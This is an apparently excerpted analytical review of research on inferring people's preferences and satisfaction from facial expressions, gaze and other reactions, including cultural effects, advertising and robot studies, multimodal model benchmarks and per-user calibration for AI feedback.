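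### Reading people from other cultures

People read emotions more accurately in members of their own culture, a pattern known as the *in-group advantage*. *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002) pooled studies of how well people recognise emotions within and across cultures. People did better than chance with every culture but best with their own national, ethnic or regional group. The advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other. Majority groups were also worse at judging the emotions of minorities than minorities were at judging theirs.

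Recognition rates can differ widely between countries. The Maricopa Community Colleges textbook *Emotions and Culture* reports that 95% of Americans in a 1987 study matched a smile to happiness, compared with 69% of Sumatrans. For matching a wrinkled nose to disgust, the figures were 86% of Americans and 60% of Japanese. These 26-percentage-point gaps do not directly measure the in-group advantage, because people may also have been unfamiliar with the task or understood the translated words differently.

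A *balanced design* solves part of this problem by having each group judge faces from every group. If Americans do better with American faces and Japanese people do better with Japanese faces, neither group is simply worse at the test. Elfenbein and Ambady found that accuracy across cultures was lower in balanced studies, so unbalanced designs probably don't fully explain the in-group advantage.

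One explanation for the in-group advantage, people's greater accuracy in recognizing emotions expressed by members of their own group, is that cultures have *expressive dialects*, small differences in how people make the same basic expressions, like accents in speech. Another is that observers are biased against outsiders. *Hemifacial differences in the in-group advantage in emotion recognition* (Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues, 2004) compared the two explanations using composite faces made from only the left or only the right halves of people's faces. Observers in the US, India and Japan showed a larger in-group advantage with the left halves. Bias against foreigners should affect both halves equally, so the result suggests that the expressions themselves differ. *Cultural in-group advantage*, a study of African American, European American, African and European students, found an in-group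 advantage by culture more often than by race.

Matsumoto doubts the dialect theory. He and his colleagues asked 548 American, immigrant American, Japanese and British observers to name the emotions in photographs of Olympic judo athletes. In all four groups, observers did better with faces closer to the standard expressions, and mostly the same faces were easy or hard for every group. Matsumoto argues that dialects would have made these patterns differ between cultures. But this evidence doesn't rule dialects out, because the groups could find the same faces hard and still do slightly better with people from their own country.

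Most of these studies asked people to name emotions, which is harder than telling a good reaction from a bad one. Ekman describes an easier test, in which American and Japanese observers watched recordings of students from both countries and guessed whether each student was watching a stressful film of surgery or a neutral travel film. Observers from the two countries made almost the same judgments, whichever country the student came from. However, the two films differed far more than most pairs of chatbot answers do.

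Observers also differ in how they interpret a weak expression. Matsumoto, Kasri and Kooken (1999), in *American-Japanese Cultural Differences in Judgements of Expression Intensity and Subjective Experience*, asked people to rate how strong an expression looked and how strongly the person felt. Americans rated the expression as stronger, but Japanese observers inferred a stronger feeling, perhaps because they were allowing for restraint. One person labelling a training set could therefore record a slight smile as mild amusement, and another could record the same smile as real pleasure.

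### Universal and culture-specific meanings

Universalists such as Ekman and Matsumoto think that the basic-emotion view holds in every culture, despite differences in display rules. Ekman notes that when people in 21 countries matched photographs to a list of emotions, a majority in every country chose the expected word for happiness, sadness and disgust. Crivelli and Fridlund reply that a majority does not make something universal. They point out that about 90% of people in every culture are right-handed, yet nobody claims that right-handedness is universal.

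There is also evidence that the same facial expression can mean different things in different places. UC Santa Barbara's *Strategic Expression* describes Crivelli's research with Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, who threaten others with the expression that Western researchers had called the universal face of fear. Adjusting for intensity could not correct a decoder that confused threat with fear.

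The comparison of the US and Japan supports the universalists, because rescaling removed most of the difference. But it involved internet users in two countries that have a lot of contact, and contact seems to make people better at reading one another. Smiles of approval may also vary less in meaning than expressions of fear. A developer could rescale the readings in a new country and compare the decoder's predictions with users' own ratings to find out which kind of difference matters there. If the predictions were still much worse than in the original country, the developer would probably need to retrain the decoder on local reactions.

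## How accurately people and software guess preferences from a viewer's face

Culture, the presence of other people and personal habits all affect what a face shows. To measure how often guesses based on a face are right, researchers film people looking at something, ask them what they preferred, and have someone else guess the answer from the video. The guesses are slightly better than chance when the material is mild and the observer sees only one viewer. Higher scores come mostly from studies of funny material, strong opinions or whole audiences.

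### Secretly filmed faces

North, Todorov and Osherson (2010, *Inferring the preferences of others from spontaneous, low-emotional facial expressions*) filmed eight people as they compared pairs of images. A webcam recorded them secretly, so they had no reason to smile for it. Each viewer saw 12 pairs in each of four categories, and judged which of two people was more attractive, which cartoon was funnier, which painting looked better and which animal was cuter. The two images appeared one after the other, and the viewer chose after both had gone. Then 56 other people watched the recordings without seeing the images and guessed which image each viewer had preferred.

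Observers beat the 50% expected by chance in all four categories, but only cartoons gave them a large advantage. Masip, North and colleagues (2014), who later ran software on the same recordings, report the observers' accuracy in *Automated Prediction of Preferences Using Facial Expressions* as 54.7% for people, 67.6% for cartoons, 56.1% for paintings and 54.8% for animals. In every category except cartoons, observers got about one more pair right in every 20 than expected by chance.

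Cartoons may have been easier because amusement shows on the face more than other positive feelings do. But the cartoon recordings also lasted seven seconds and the others only three, so observers saw more of each reaction.

Observers rated some viewers as more expressive than others, but these ratings did not predict whose preferences they could guess. With only eight viewers, a correlation between expressivity and readability would have to exceed about .7 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. But Kavanagh and colleagues later also found that people who moved their faces more were no easier to read.

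A choice between two images doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one of them. In *Accuracy of Inferring Self- and Other-Preferences from Spontaneous Facial Expressions*, North, Todorov and Osherson (2012) therefore asked 28 students to rate 72 images of people, paintings and animals on a scale from −10 to 10. A hidden camera filmed the students as they viewed each image for three seconds, before they rated it. At least a month later, 26 of the students came back, and each guessed the ratings from the three-second clips of themselves and three other students.

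The researchers correlated guesses with ratings separately for each student filmed, across the 24 images in a category, so a generally cheerful face could not raise the correlation.

| Images | Reading other people | Reading oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | .14 | .15 |
| Animals | .21 | .24 |
| People | .06 | .21 |
| All three | .14 | .19 |

A correlation of .14 accounts for about 2% of the variation in ratings. North and colleagues convert it to an accuracy of 57% in a two-way choice, close to the result of their first experiment. The students had clear likes and dislikes. In each category, the typical student's highest and lowest ratings were at least 17 points apart on a scale that spans 20. Yet observers could tell very little about these preferences from the students' faces.

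People were not reliably better at reading their own faces than other people's. The largest gap was for attractiveness, and it could have been due to chance (p = .06). The experiment had only 26 people, so it could have missed a small advantage, but the researchers suggest that most people know little about how their own faces look to others. Users who watch silent recordings of themselves and try to work out what they thought are therefore unlikely to give good labels. Asking them about an answer when they read it would work better.

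North and colleagues also kept every recording. They point out that selecting clips for obvious expressions could have inflated the correlations. Webcam footage of someone reading isn't selected this way, and most of it will show little facial expression.

### Software on the same recordings

Masip and colleagues tested whether a computer could make the same guesses. They started with 384 pairs of videos. They dropped one viewer because she chewed gum throughout, along with any pair in which something such as a hand hid part of the face. This left 235 pairs, so 39% were unusable even though the viewers sat in front of a camera in a laboratory.

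Their software tracked 66 points on the face and measured how much the spread of these points changed during the middle third of each video. For the simplest method, which involved no training, the researchers assumed that viewers moved their faces more when looking at the image they preferred. They then noticed that viewers moved more for unattractive people and for animals that were not cute, so they reversed the prediction in those two categories. They also trained a classifier that could weight each point separately. The table compares accuracy on the 235 usable pairs.

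| Images | Human observers | Movement rule | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.4% | 59.1% | 59.4% |
| Cartoons | 65.5% | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Paintings | 56.2% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Animals | 59.0% | 54.0% | 45.8% |

Across all the pairs, this movement rule scored 58.3% and a second version of it scored 58.7%. The human observers averaged about 58.5%.

That apparent tie depends on the reversal, which the researchers made after looking at the data. Without it, the two versions would have scored 51.5% and 50.2%, about chance. The trained classifier is better evidence because it learned from examples whether more movement meant more or less liking, and it still averaged about 58%. However, its training and test videos could come from the same seven people, so it may have learned some of their personal habits instead of a rule that would work on a stranger.

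Masip and colleagues also suggest that people and software succeeded on different pairs, which would leave room for a better algorithm, but the calculation they describe cannot show this. They correlated the observers' percentage correct on each pair with the amount of movement in the first video minus the amount in the second. If viewers prefer the first image about half the time, this correlation will be close to zero even when people and software make identical guesses.

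Face-tracking software has improved a great deal since 2014, so these numbers are a historical baseline. Anyone can run the same test on a newer model, because the researchers published the recordings and the viewers' choices.

### Individual viewers of funny advertisements

Advertising research has produced much higher scores. For *Automatic measurement of ad preferences from facial responses gathered over the Internet*, McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2014) recorded people through their own webcams as they watched Super Bowl advertisements for Doritos, Google and Volkswagen. The software divided each recording into 20 parts and measured the strongest smile in each. It learned from these 20 numbers to distinguish viewers who said they loved the advertisement from those who said it was not their thing. The researchers trained it on two advertisements and tested it on the third.

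The AUC was .82, where random guessing would give .5. The accuracy was 81%, but 86% of viewers liked what they saw, so labelling every viewer satisfied would have been more accurate.

The software found 72% of the dissatisfied viewers, but 236 of the 378 viewers it classified as disliking an advertisement had said they loved it. Many of the errors involved people who hardly moved their faces. A better smile detector could not remove all the errors and raised the AUC only from .80 to .82.

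All three advertisements were meant to be at least somewhat amusing, and smiling reveals amusement better than it reveals anything else. Smiles in the last quarter of an advertisement were most closely related to liking it, probably in part because the jokes tended to come near the end. A viewer who admired an advertisement without finding it funny would have been harder to identify. In some recordings, viewers had company and smiled at each other.

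The researchers also left out everyone who gave the middle answer, that the advertisement was okay. Dropping such cases raises the score without making any face easier to read. For example, if smiling and liking both followed a bell curve and correlated at .30, smiling would separate viewers above the median in liking from those below it with an AUC of about .64. Comparing only the top and bottom quarters would raise the AUC to about .71. An assistant's users will often think an answer is okay, and a decoder has to interpret their faces too.

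Finally, the test mostly compared one viewer with another. It did not measure whether the software could tell which of two advertisements the same person preferred. North and colleagues made that kind of comparison, and a personal assistant would need to make it too.

### Averaging over an audience

In a larger study, *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent*, McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2015) tried to predict how popular an advertisement was instead of who liked it. The 1,223 participants, from France, Germany, the UK and the US, each watched ten advertisements from a set of 170 and rated each one from 1 to 5.

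The software detected no smile, raised eyebrow, disgust or other pleasant or unpleasant expression on viewers' faces in 82.8% of the frames that contained a visible face. In 63% of the recordings, no expression score ever rose above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample was also limited to people who agreed to camera use, and only 49% of those with a working webcam did.

But about 72 people watched each advertisement, and from their averaged reactions the software distinguished advertisements above the median in liking from the rest with an AUC of .78. Adding the product category and the country raised this to .84. McDuff and colleagues do not give a score for category and country alone, so it isn't clear how much of the .84 depends on the reactions. The software's mistakes included popular advertisements that had produced as little expression as unpopular ones.

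Averaging helps because the things that make one person smile or frown for private reasons tend to cancel out. Suppose one viewer's smiling has a correlation of r with how much people in general like an advertisement, and viewers' smiles have nothing else in common. If a researcher averages the smiles of n viewers, the correlation becomes

√(n r² / (1 + (n − 1) r²))

With r = .14 for a single viewer, the average over 8 viewers correlates at .37 with general liking, and the average over 72 viewers correlates at .77. The same weak signal can therefore be a good measure of how much viewers in general like an advertisement, but a very poor measure of how much one person likes it.

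Films show the same difference between an audience and its members. In *Predicting Movie Ratings from Audience Behaviors*, Navarathna, Lucey and colleagues (2014) used an infrared camera to film about 250 people in a dark screening room as they watched one of ten family films, usually in groups of about eight. Annotators who reviewed some of the footage saw no activity about 90% of the time. The researchers therefore measured small movements of the face and body and used them to predict each film's Rotten Tomatoes audience score, which runs from 0 to 100.

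Predictions from individual viewers had a typical error of 21.2 points. Ignoring the viewers and guessing the average score of the other nine films would do just as well, with an error of about 21 points. When the researchers instead measured whether audience members moved in similar ways at the same time, the error fell to 12.7 points.

With only ten films, even the better result is uncertain. Navarathna and colleagues also chose the time window that gave the best predictions for these films, which probably makes the method look more accurate than it would be on new ones. Their predictions were closer to the films' reputations than to the ratings given by the people they had filmed, where the error was about 17 points.

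Averaging reactions across people is of limited use for chatbots, which usually write each answer for one person. A company could pool reactions to similar answers, but this would show what users tend to like, not what a particular user thought.

### Current multimodal models

*Multimodal models* accept images or video as well as text. Unlike older face-reading software, they can use information about what a person was watching along with how the person reacted. *ReactionBench* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on material from reaction videos, in which people film themselves for an online audience as they watch something. The models received one frame per second without sound.

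One task was to judge how strong a reaction was. Human raters scored moments from 0 to 3, and the researchers checked whether a model ordered pairs of moments from the same video the same way as the raters' average scores. Individual raters, compared with the average of the others, ordered only 60.7% of the pairs correctly, because raters often disagreed about how strong a reaction was. Models that scored each moment separately got between 58.7% and 66.1% right. Most did about as well as a single human rater, and one, Qwen3.6-27B, did clearly better.

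The models did worse when they had to score all the moments in a video at once, and GPT-5 fell about nine percentage points below the human raters. Developers who use such models should therefore test different ways of requesting the scores as well as different models.

Another task was to work out which of four moments in a video the person was reacting to. GPT-5 did best, scoring 50.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. But it seems to have relied very little on the face. In a follow-up with 109 of these items, GPT-5 scored 42.2% with the correct reaction, 38.5% with another viewer's reaction, and 37.6% with no reaction. Differences this small could be due to chance.

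GPT-5 probably picked the moment that most people would react to, such as a dinosaur lunging at the camera. This strategy is sensible for the task but would be a serious fault in a reaction mapping, because a model that guesses how a typical reader would feel about an answer uses no information from the actual reader. A developer can detect this fault by swapping the faces, as Zhao and colleagues did, and checking whether the predictions change.

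The reactions were also much stronger than those of someone reading alone. A Gemini model had picked promising moments for the raters, favouring visible or audible responses, and the people in the videos were performing for subscribers. The raters judged how strong a reaction looked, not whether the person liked what they saw. Zhao and colleagues say the benchmark is not intended for inferring private mental states.

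Current models can therefore judge the visible strength of a reaction about as well as a single human rater, but this does not mean they can judge liking equally well. When Masip and colleagues used the viewers' own choices as the standard, people and simple software both scored about 58%, and *ReactionBench* does not show whether a current model would do better.

### Agreement with labellers

Many tests of face-reading software use labels from observers, because paying people to label videos is easier than finding out what the people in them felt. In the 2026 benchmark *Chehre*, for example, people made facial expressions in response to emoji, and observers labelled the results. One task's instructions are to "Classify the visible facial expression only". A high score shows that a model can describe faces as observers would. Because the expressions were posed, the score is not evidence that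 the model can detect what anyone felt.

Such a score can be misleading. Suppose labellers watch recordings of 100 people reading an answer, guess whether each person liked it, and are right about 60 of them. A model then agrees with the labellers on 95 of the 100 recordings. Because it differs from them on only five, it must be right about between 55 and 65 of the readers. A developer who reports 95% accuracy is reporting how often the model matches the labellers' guesses.

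In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) compared how models and observers described the emotions of people in videos working with a robot. Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions scored .860 for similarity in meaning to the observers', where 1 is a perfect match. The score measures only how closely the model matched the observers, because the comparison did not include what the people in the videos said they felt.

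A similarity score is not a percentage of correct answers. An older system that combined face reading with object detection scored .771 against the observers, even though its output was sometimes as vague as "neutral person". When Hong and colleagues reduced each system's output to a single emotion word, Gemini's lead shrank to .808 against .799, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of Gemini's advantage seems to have come from describing the scene as an observer would, rather than from reading the face more accurately.

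Context can still prevent some mistakes. The older system often gave a negative description where observers saw someone who was calm or concentrating, while Gemini tended to recognise concentration. But a model trained on observers' labels will also learn their errors, such as mistaking a student's frown over a difficult proof for annoyance. Adding more labellers will not correct such an error if most of them make it too. The advertising studies avoided this problem by asking the viewers themselves.

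## How accurately reactions to robots and AI answers have been decoded

People and simple software are right about 58% of the time when they guess from a face which of two pictures someone preferred. A machine that learns from its users has to interpret their reactions to its own behaviour, often while the users are busy with something else. Most attempts at this have scored above chance, but several gave people unusual reasons to react, and the most impressive score comes from only 46 conversations.

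### Watching a taxi earn money

Cui and colleagues recorded 17 people, mostly computer science students, as they watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger it picked up, and lost $1 when it hit a roadblock and $5 when it hit a parked car. Each observer started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each session, kept the profits, and exchanged the remaining chips for a gift card at the end.

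The researchers made the taxi drive badly by having it choose at random whether to aim for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. It also sometimes changed course partway, which they hoped would provoke reactions. They told the observers only that they were recording reactions for research.

The six authors first tested whether they could read the faces themselves. Each author watched one recording of every observer alongside a replay of the game, with coloured masks hiding what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. The table gives each author's average Kendall's tau and the equivalent share of pairs ranked correctly.

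| Author | Average tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best | .569 | 78% |
| Second | .294 | 65% |
| Third | .255 | 63% |
| Fourth | .216 | 61% |
| Fifth | .098 | 55% |
| Sixth | −.176 | 41% |
| Average | .209 | 60% |

Someone ranking the objects at random for 17 observers would average between about −.30 and .30 95% of the time. Only the best author's average falls outside that range. Cui and colleagues conclude that the faces contained enough information to rank the objects, but that people differ in how well they can use it.

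The average of 60% is close to the scores for pictures, although the authors had more evidence. They watched each observer react repeatedly during a stretch of play, while people guessing about pictures saw a few seconds of video for each choice.

The authors then trained a network on two of each observer's three sessions and tested it on the third. It ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = .0024), but its scores varied widely between observers. On the recordings that the authors had judged themselves, it mostly failed with the observers they had also found difficult. Some people's faces therefore seem to have been hard for both humans and software to read. Because the network was trained on other sessions with the same 17 people, this test doesn't show how well it would work on someone new.

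Smiles were common in the recordings but were not strongly linked to either good or bad events, whereas in the studies of funny advertisements smiling was the main sign of liking. Frowns tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow gains, typically after about a second and a half. No single gesture clearly distinguished a $1 loss from a $5 loss.

Fourteen of the observers also watched a robot arm sort rubbish. They earned $2 when it put a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else. The researchers used the network they had trained on the taxi game to score eight of the robot's performances from the observers' reactions. They averaged the scores across observers, and the resulting ranking agreed with the robot's actual earnings at a tau of .70. This suggests that a network trained on reactions to one task can work on another, but the average gives little indication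 of how well it worked for each observer.

In a final test, ten new people watched a taxi that adjusted its driving to their facial reactions. It earned more than a randomly driven taxi in nine of ten sessions, and significantly more in eight. In seven sessions, the most probable ranking at the end put passengers first, compared with a one-in-three chance for a random guess. The system reached that result with much certainty in only three sessions.

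The taxi only had to identify which of three objects to pursue, and it could combine reactions from a whole session. Success in nine sessions out of ten therefore does not mean that the network interpreted 90% of reactions correctly.

### What payment and isolation change

Observers were paid according to the taxi's earnings, so the researchers knew what each event was worth without asking anyone how they felt. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the payment scheme. If an observer found the crashes hilarious and didn't care about a few dollars, the network would be marked wrong for detecting her delight at a crash.

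Payment also gave everyone the same preferences, so the taxi experiment doesn't test whether faces reveal differences in what people want. A personal assistant has to discover such differences, for example that one user wants short answers and another wants long ones.

The money probably also made reactions stronger than those of chatbot users, few of whom immediately lose $5 when they get a bad answer. The researchers used poker chips to make gains and losses feel real, and they let observers choose a taxi, though the choice changed only its appearance.

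Each observer sat alone in a room with nothing to do except watch, so most reactions were probably about the taxi. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people outside the laboratory are often busy with their own tasks, and a decoder would first have to work out whether a reaction is about the machine. Isolation could also have made the faces harder to read, because people tend to smile less when alone.

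The ten people in the final test were not paid. The COVID-19 pandemic had made laboratory sessions impractical, so the researchers recruited friends and ran the test in people's homes, without the practice drive that earlier observers had. Cui and colleagues suspect that these changes worsened the results. If so, the method may not depend on payment, but friends helping with an experiment may react more than ordinary users would.

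### People who knew their faces counted

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam spent up to 15 minutes training a program to play a version of Super Mario, pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. The program learned through TAMER, a method that models the trainer's rewards and chooses actions it predicts the trainer will reward. The study had 561 participants aged 6 to 72, of whom 498 remained after exclusions.

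The researchers told about half of the trainers that the program would also learn from their facial expressions, with happy faces counting as reward and sad faces as punishment, but it learned only from their key presses. Some trainers also saw a leaderboard comparing their program's score with those of relatives or friends training other programs in the same room.

A neural network then used the two seconds of video around each key press to predict which key the person had pressed. The researchers tested it only on people whose faces were not in the training data. Random guessing would have been right about half the time.

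| | Not told that faces counted | Told that faces counted |
|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | 66% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 78% |

Knowing that their faces counted made people easier to read, and they moved their mouths more. The leaderboard had a larger effect on how easy they were to read, even for people who had no reason to pose. Competing against relatives may have made them care more about the game, or the relatives may have served as an audience.

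Of these four scores, 66% is the closest to what a passive system might achieve, but such a system would not have the key presses. Each press marked a moment when the trainer had a definite opinion, so the network never had to find those moments or interpret a face that showed no opinion. Trainers also pressed the keys much less often after the early part of the session, and a camera would keep recording during the long stretches between presses, when the meaning of a face is less clear.

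Li and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if the program had learned from the network's guesses. In the three groups with the lowest accuracy, the program did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the group with 78% accuracy, its score reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when the researchers supplied the correct key presses. So accuracy well above chance can still be too low to be of much use.

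The published accuracies are averages for each group, so the network could have been moderately accurate with nearly everyone, or very accurate with some people and useless with others.

### Reactions to a partner in a game

People doing a task alongside a machine also react to their own successes and mistakes. In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded people through their webcams as they played Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. In one game the partner came to help before it had destroyed all the enemies on its own side, and in the other it finished its own side first. Afterwards, 60% of the 194 players preferred late help, 26% preferred early help and 14% had no preference.

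The researchers tried to predict these preferences from survey answers alone, and then from survey answers combined with facial movement, gaze and head position. They graded the predictions by F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, averaged over the three possible preferences. Always predicting late help scores .25, and guessing at random in proportion to how common each preference was scores .33.

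| Type of classifier | Survey answers only | With nonverbal data |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | .50 | .56 |
| Random forest | .52 | .55 |
| Neural network | .51 | .54 |
| Nearest neighbours | .50 | .47 |

Nonverbal data slightly improved three of the four classifiers and made the fourth worse. The improvements may be partly luck, because the researchers tried 20 ways of summarising the nonverbal data and reported the best score for each classifier, which gave the models with nonverbal data more chances to do well.

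The survey also asked players how much they liked the partner's behaviour in each game, which is almost the same as asking which behaviour they preferred. The published comparison doesn't include a model that used only faces, so it doesn't show how much a system could learn without asking players.

Information about the game also helped, raising the highest score to .60. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a recording that shows why. A player looks confused and upset, as if her partner had done something wrong, but she is reacting to having just lost her first life. Candon says that learning from such reactions alone was so hard that she began combining them with deliberate feedback.

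Her later work also uses a different kind of implicit signal, people's physical actions during a shared task. *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) presents a learning method that combines these actions with button presses. For example, if someone puts aside an ingredient that a robot has just handed over, the robot can infer that the timing was wrong, regardless of the person's facial expression.

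People's reactions may also fade as they get used to a machine. Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, recorded 72 people playing six games of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot, Nao. The robot's spaceship crossed to the player's side three times in each of games 3 and 4, and once near the end of games 5 and 6. Players moved their faces more during the earlier crossings than during those in the last two games. The last crossings came at a different stage of play, which could explain some of the difference. But players also moved their faces more at the first crossing in game 3 than at the third crossing in game 4, although the robot was using the same strategy both times.

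The same paper describes a robot that photographed 40 people, telling them jokes and giving them instructions. Their facial movement declined slightly over the session, though it tended to increase as each photograph approached. Candon and colleagues caution that the trend was weak and that many other things affect expression. Still, a decoder that treated less movement as less approval could wrongly classify a user as losing interest when the user had only grown used to the robot.

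### Satisfaction with a museum robot

Newer work is closer to everyday conversation with an AI system. For *Classification of User Satisfaction in HRI with Social Signals in the Wild*, Schiffmann, Jeschke and Richert (2025) placed a talking robot head called Mira near the entrance of the Deutsches Museum Bonn. Mira answered visitors' questions from a prepared database, or with the language model Llama 3 when the database had no suitable answer.

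The researchers analysed 46 conversations, which lasted a little over two minutes on average. Afterwards each visitor rated five statements about the experience, including ones about whether they were satisfied and whether it was clear when the robot was listening. The researchers tested whether software could separate the 15 least satisfied visitors from the other 31 using facial expressions, posture, movement and distance from the robot.

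The researchers tried 12 combinations of measurements and classifiers. Their accuracy ranged from 69.5%, hardly better than the 67% they would have got by labelling every visitor as satisfied, to 97.8%, which is one mistake in 46.

That near-perfect result probably overstates the true accuracy. The researchers calculated 783 statistics for each of 23 measurements, about 18,000 numbers per visitor, and kept the ten that best separated the two groups. Even if none of the 18,000 were related to satisfaction, about 18 would pass a test at the .001 level by chance.

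They then tested the software on each visitor after training it on the other 45. This is a fair test only if that visitor's data were not used to choose the ten statistics. The paper gives a single list of ten for all 46 visitors, which suggests that the researchers used everyone's data to choose them. Schiffmann and colleagues warn that the high scores may partly reflect overfitting, meaning the software learned accidental features of these visitors that would not recur in others.

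A simpler set of measurements, such as how long a visitor leaned forward or looked away, was designed to imitate what a human coder would note. It gave accuracies between 70% and 83%. These measurements came from a large pool of candidates, so their accuracies could be inflated too.

The study doesn't show how much the face contributed. Most of the selected measurements describe the head, the body or the visitor's distance from the robot, and the researchers had earlier found that users made few expressive faces or clear gestures such as nods. Each visitor also gave only one set of ratings for the whole conversation, but training a reward model requires knowing which answers were good. A visitor may have liked four of Mira's answers and been annoyed by the fifth.

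### Mouse and gaze during chatbot use

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well people's faces predict their own ratings of individual chatbot answers. The museum study comes close, but its visitors talked to a robot and rated the conversation as a whole. The nearest study of chatbot answers on a screen used a webcam to estimate where people were looking and did not analyse their facial expressions.

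In that study, Chang and colleagues asked online workers to question chatbots about topics such as people or events they had heard of but did not know well. In the main experiment, two chatbots answered side by side and the worker chose the better answer. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and an estimate of where the worker was looking, but it did not store video.

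Reward models given only the text predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same answers and no extra training, was right 53% of the time. The text gave few clues about which answer a worker would choose, because the chatbots were all fairly good and the workers were not experts. With mouse and gaze data, accuracy rose to 64%.

The most useful measurements were of how long people spent on an answer and how far they read. Workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and were more likely to reach its end. Mouse data was more informative than the gaze estimates, as accuracy was 63% without gaze data and 61% without mouse data. This is partly because people have to move the mouse into a long answer to scroll through it. For short answers, the model relied more on gaze.

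The gain of nine percentage points is probably an overestimate. The researchers used all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing, to select the 50 most useful measurements. When they kept every measurement, accuracy was 61%. The workers also knew they had to choose between the answers before they could ask another question, and some of the measurements covered the time they spent filling in their ratings. Someone using a chatbot for their own purposes may skim one answer and move on.

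The workers read in very different ways. Some went steadily to the end, some stopped partway and returned to earlier passages, and some barely read the answer. If such habits affected what the measurements meant, knowing who was reading should have improved the model's predictions. But when the researchers added labels identifying the five most active workers, the model either didn't use them or made worse predictions, so the researchers left them out.

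This result counts against the idea that developers can improve a decoder just by giving it the identity of the person whose reactions it is decoding. It is weaker evidence against fitting a decoder to each person, because the model had no labels for the other workers, and many of its measurements compared the same worker's behaviour on two answers, which already cancels out habits such as reading slowly. Facial expressions may also vary between people more than reading behaviour does, in ways that matter for decoding. It makes sense for almost anyone to spend longer on an answer they prefer, but a lowered brow accompanied difficulty in one viewer of the video lecture and ease in another.

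### The user's next message

A chatbot can also look for dissatisfaction in the user's next message, which requires no camera. When Saito and colleagues gave classifiers only that message, the best one scored 33.1%, compared with 17.8% for guessing. But it scored nearly as high, 32.0%, when given only the chatbot's answer.

The user's message therefore added very little in this comparison, and scores varied enough between repeated tests that the difference could be due to chance. The message helped GPT-5.1 more, raising its score from 20.3% to 25.9%, but GPT-5.1 was still less accurate overall.

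Tests of facial reactions to chatbot answers need the same comparison. A decoder that is given both the answer and the face could score well just by recognising bad answers, without using the face, much as GPT-5 made little use of the faces in reaction videos. The mouse-and-gaze study provides better evidence that a reaction adds information, because its models did worse with only the text.

Saito and colleagues found that a user's message could reveal more when read alongside their previous one. One user asked for an Instagram biography for an Apple Watch shop, received a draft, and replied "SHORTER". A one-word message isn't unusual in itself, but this one was a sharp change from the full request before it. A method that looks for unusual messages scored 20.0% when given only the latest message and 32.8% when also given the one before. Other methods gained less or did worse, so an improvement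 this large may not be typical.

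## Adjusting the decoder to each person

A decoder trained on many people learns how a typical face reacts, so it misreads people who react differently. They may have unusual resting faces, react more or less strongly, move different parts of the face, or smile at things they dislike. A few seconds of video can correct some of these errors, but correcting others requires knowing what the person really thought of something. *A Survey on Personalized Affective Computing in Human-Machine Interaction* (Li, Waleed and Salam, 2023) sorts the published methods into seven families, including fine-tuning, separate models for each person, and multitask learning, where one network learns several related tasks together. Passive cues are meant to save users effort, so the main drawback of any method is the effort it requires from them.

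### Subtracting the neutral face

The simplest correction needs only the person's resting face and usual range of movement. Suppose software gives two viewers, Farah and George, the same smile score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Farah scores 0 at rest and 2.5 when she smiles most broadly. George's mouth turns up naturally, so he scores 1.5 at rest, and his broadest smile scores 4.5. A developer can put them on the same scale with the formula

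adjusted score = (score − resting score) / (broadest smile − resting score)

Farah's adjusted score is 2/2.5, or 0.8, and George's is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Farah is giving one of her broadest smiles, while George is hardly smiling. *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (2025) reports that smile intensity also varied substantially among real users talking to an artificial agent.

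A few seconds of video are enough to measure a resting face, but the person should be doing the same activity during the recording as when the decoder is used. Many people lower their brows when they read. If a developer records George's neutral face while he looks at a blank screen, the decoder may later classify his ordinary reading face as a frown.

The range takes longer to measure, because the developer has to wait for strong reactions, and a single tracking error can produce a false maximum. A common alternative is to subtract the person's average score and divide by the standard deviation. This works badly if the recordings are unrepresentative. If George loved everything he read while the camera was on, his pleased face will be scored as zero, and mild satisfaction will later look like disapproval.

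Rescaling a single measurement never changes the order of one person's scores. If George smiled more at answer A than at answer B, his rescaled score for A is still higher, so rescaling doesn't help a decoder that ranks his answers by his smile alone. It helps when a decoder applies the same threshold to everyone, learns from many people's recordings together, or adds up measurements of several movements, which need to be on comparable scales.

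Rescaling can't help with people like the invented viewers Eve, who smiled at bad answers, and Dev, who showed pleasure with his brows instead of his mouth. *CLIP-AUTT* (2026) describes similar differences in how people express pain, which one person may show by tightening their eyes and opening their mouth, and another by raising their cheeks or rapidly closing their eyelids.

### Adapting with unlabelled recordings

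A neural network turns each picture of a face into a long list of numbers, called *features*, before it classifies the expression. These features also reflect the shape of the face, the person's age and the lighting, so two people making the same expression can have quite different features. *Domain adaptation* is designed to remove these differences, often without labelled pictures of the new person.

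Researchers have tested these methods mainly on pain, stress and hesitation, not on liking. One common test uses BioVid, a set of videos of 87 people filmed with and without painful heat applied to their skin. Researchers train the software on 77 of the people, then test whether it can distinguish the strongest pain from no pain in the other ten.

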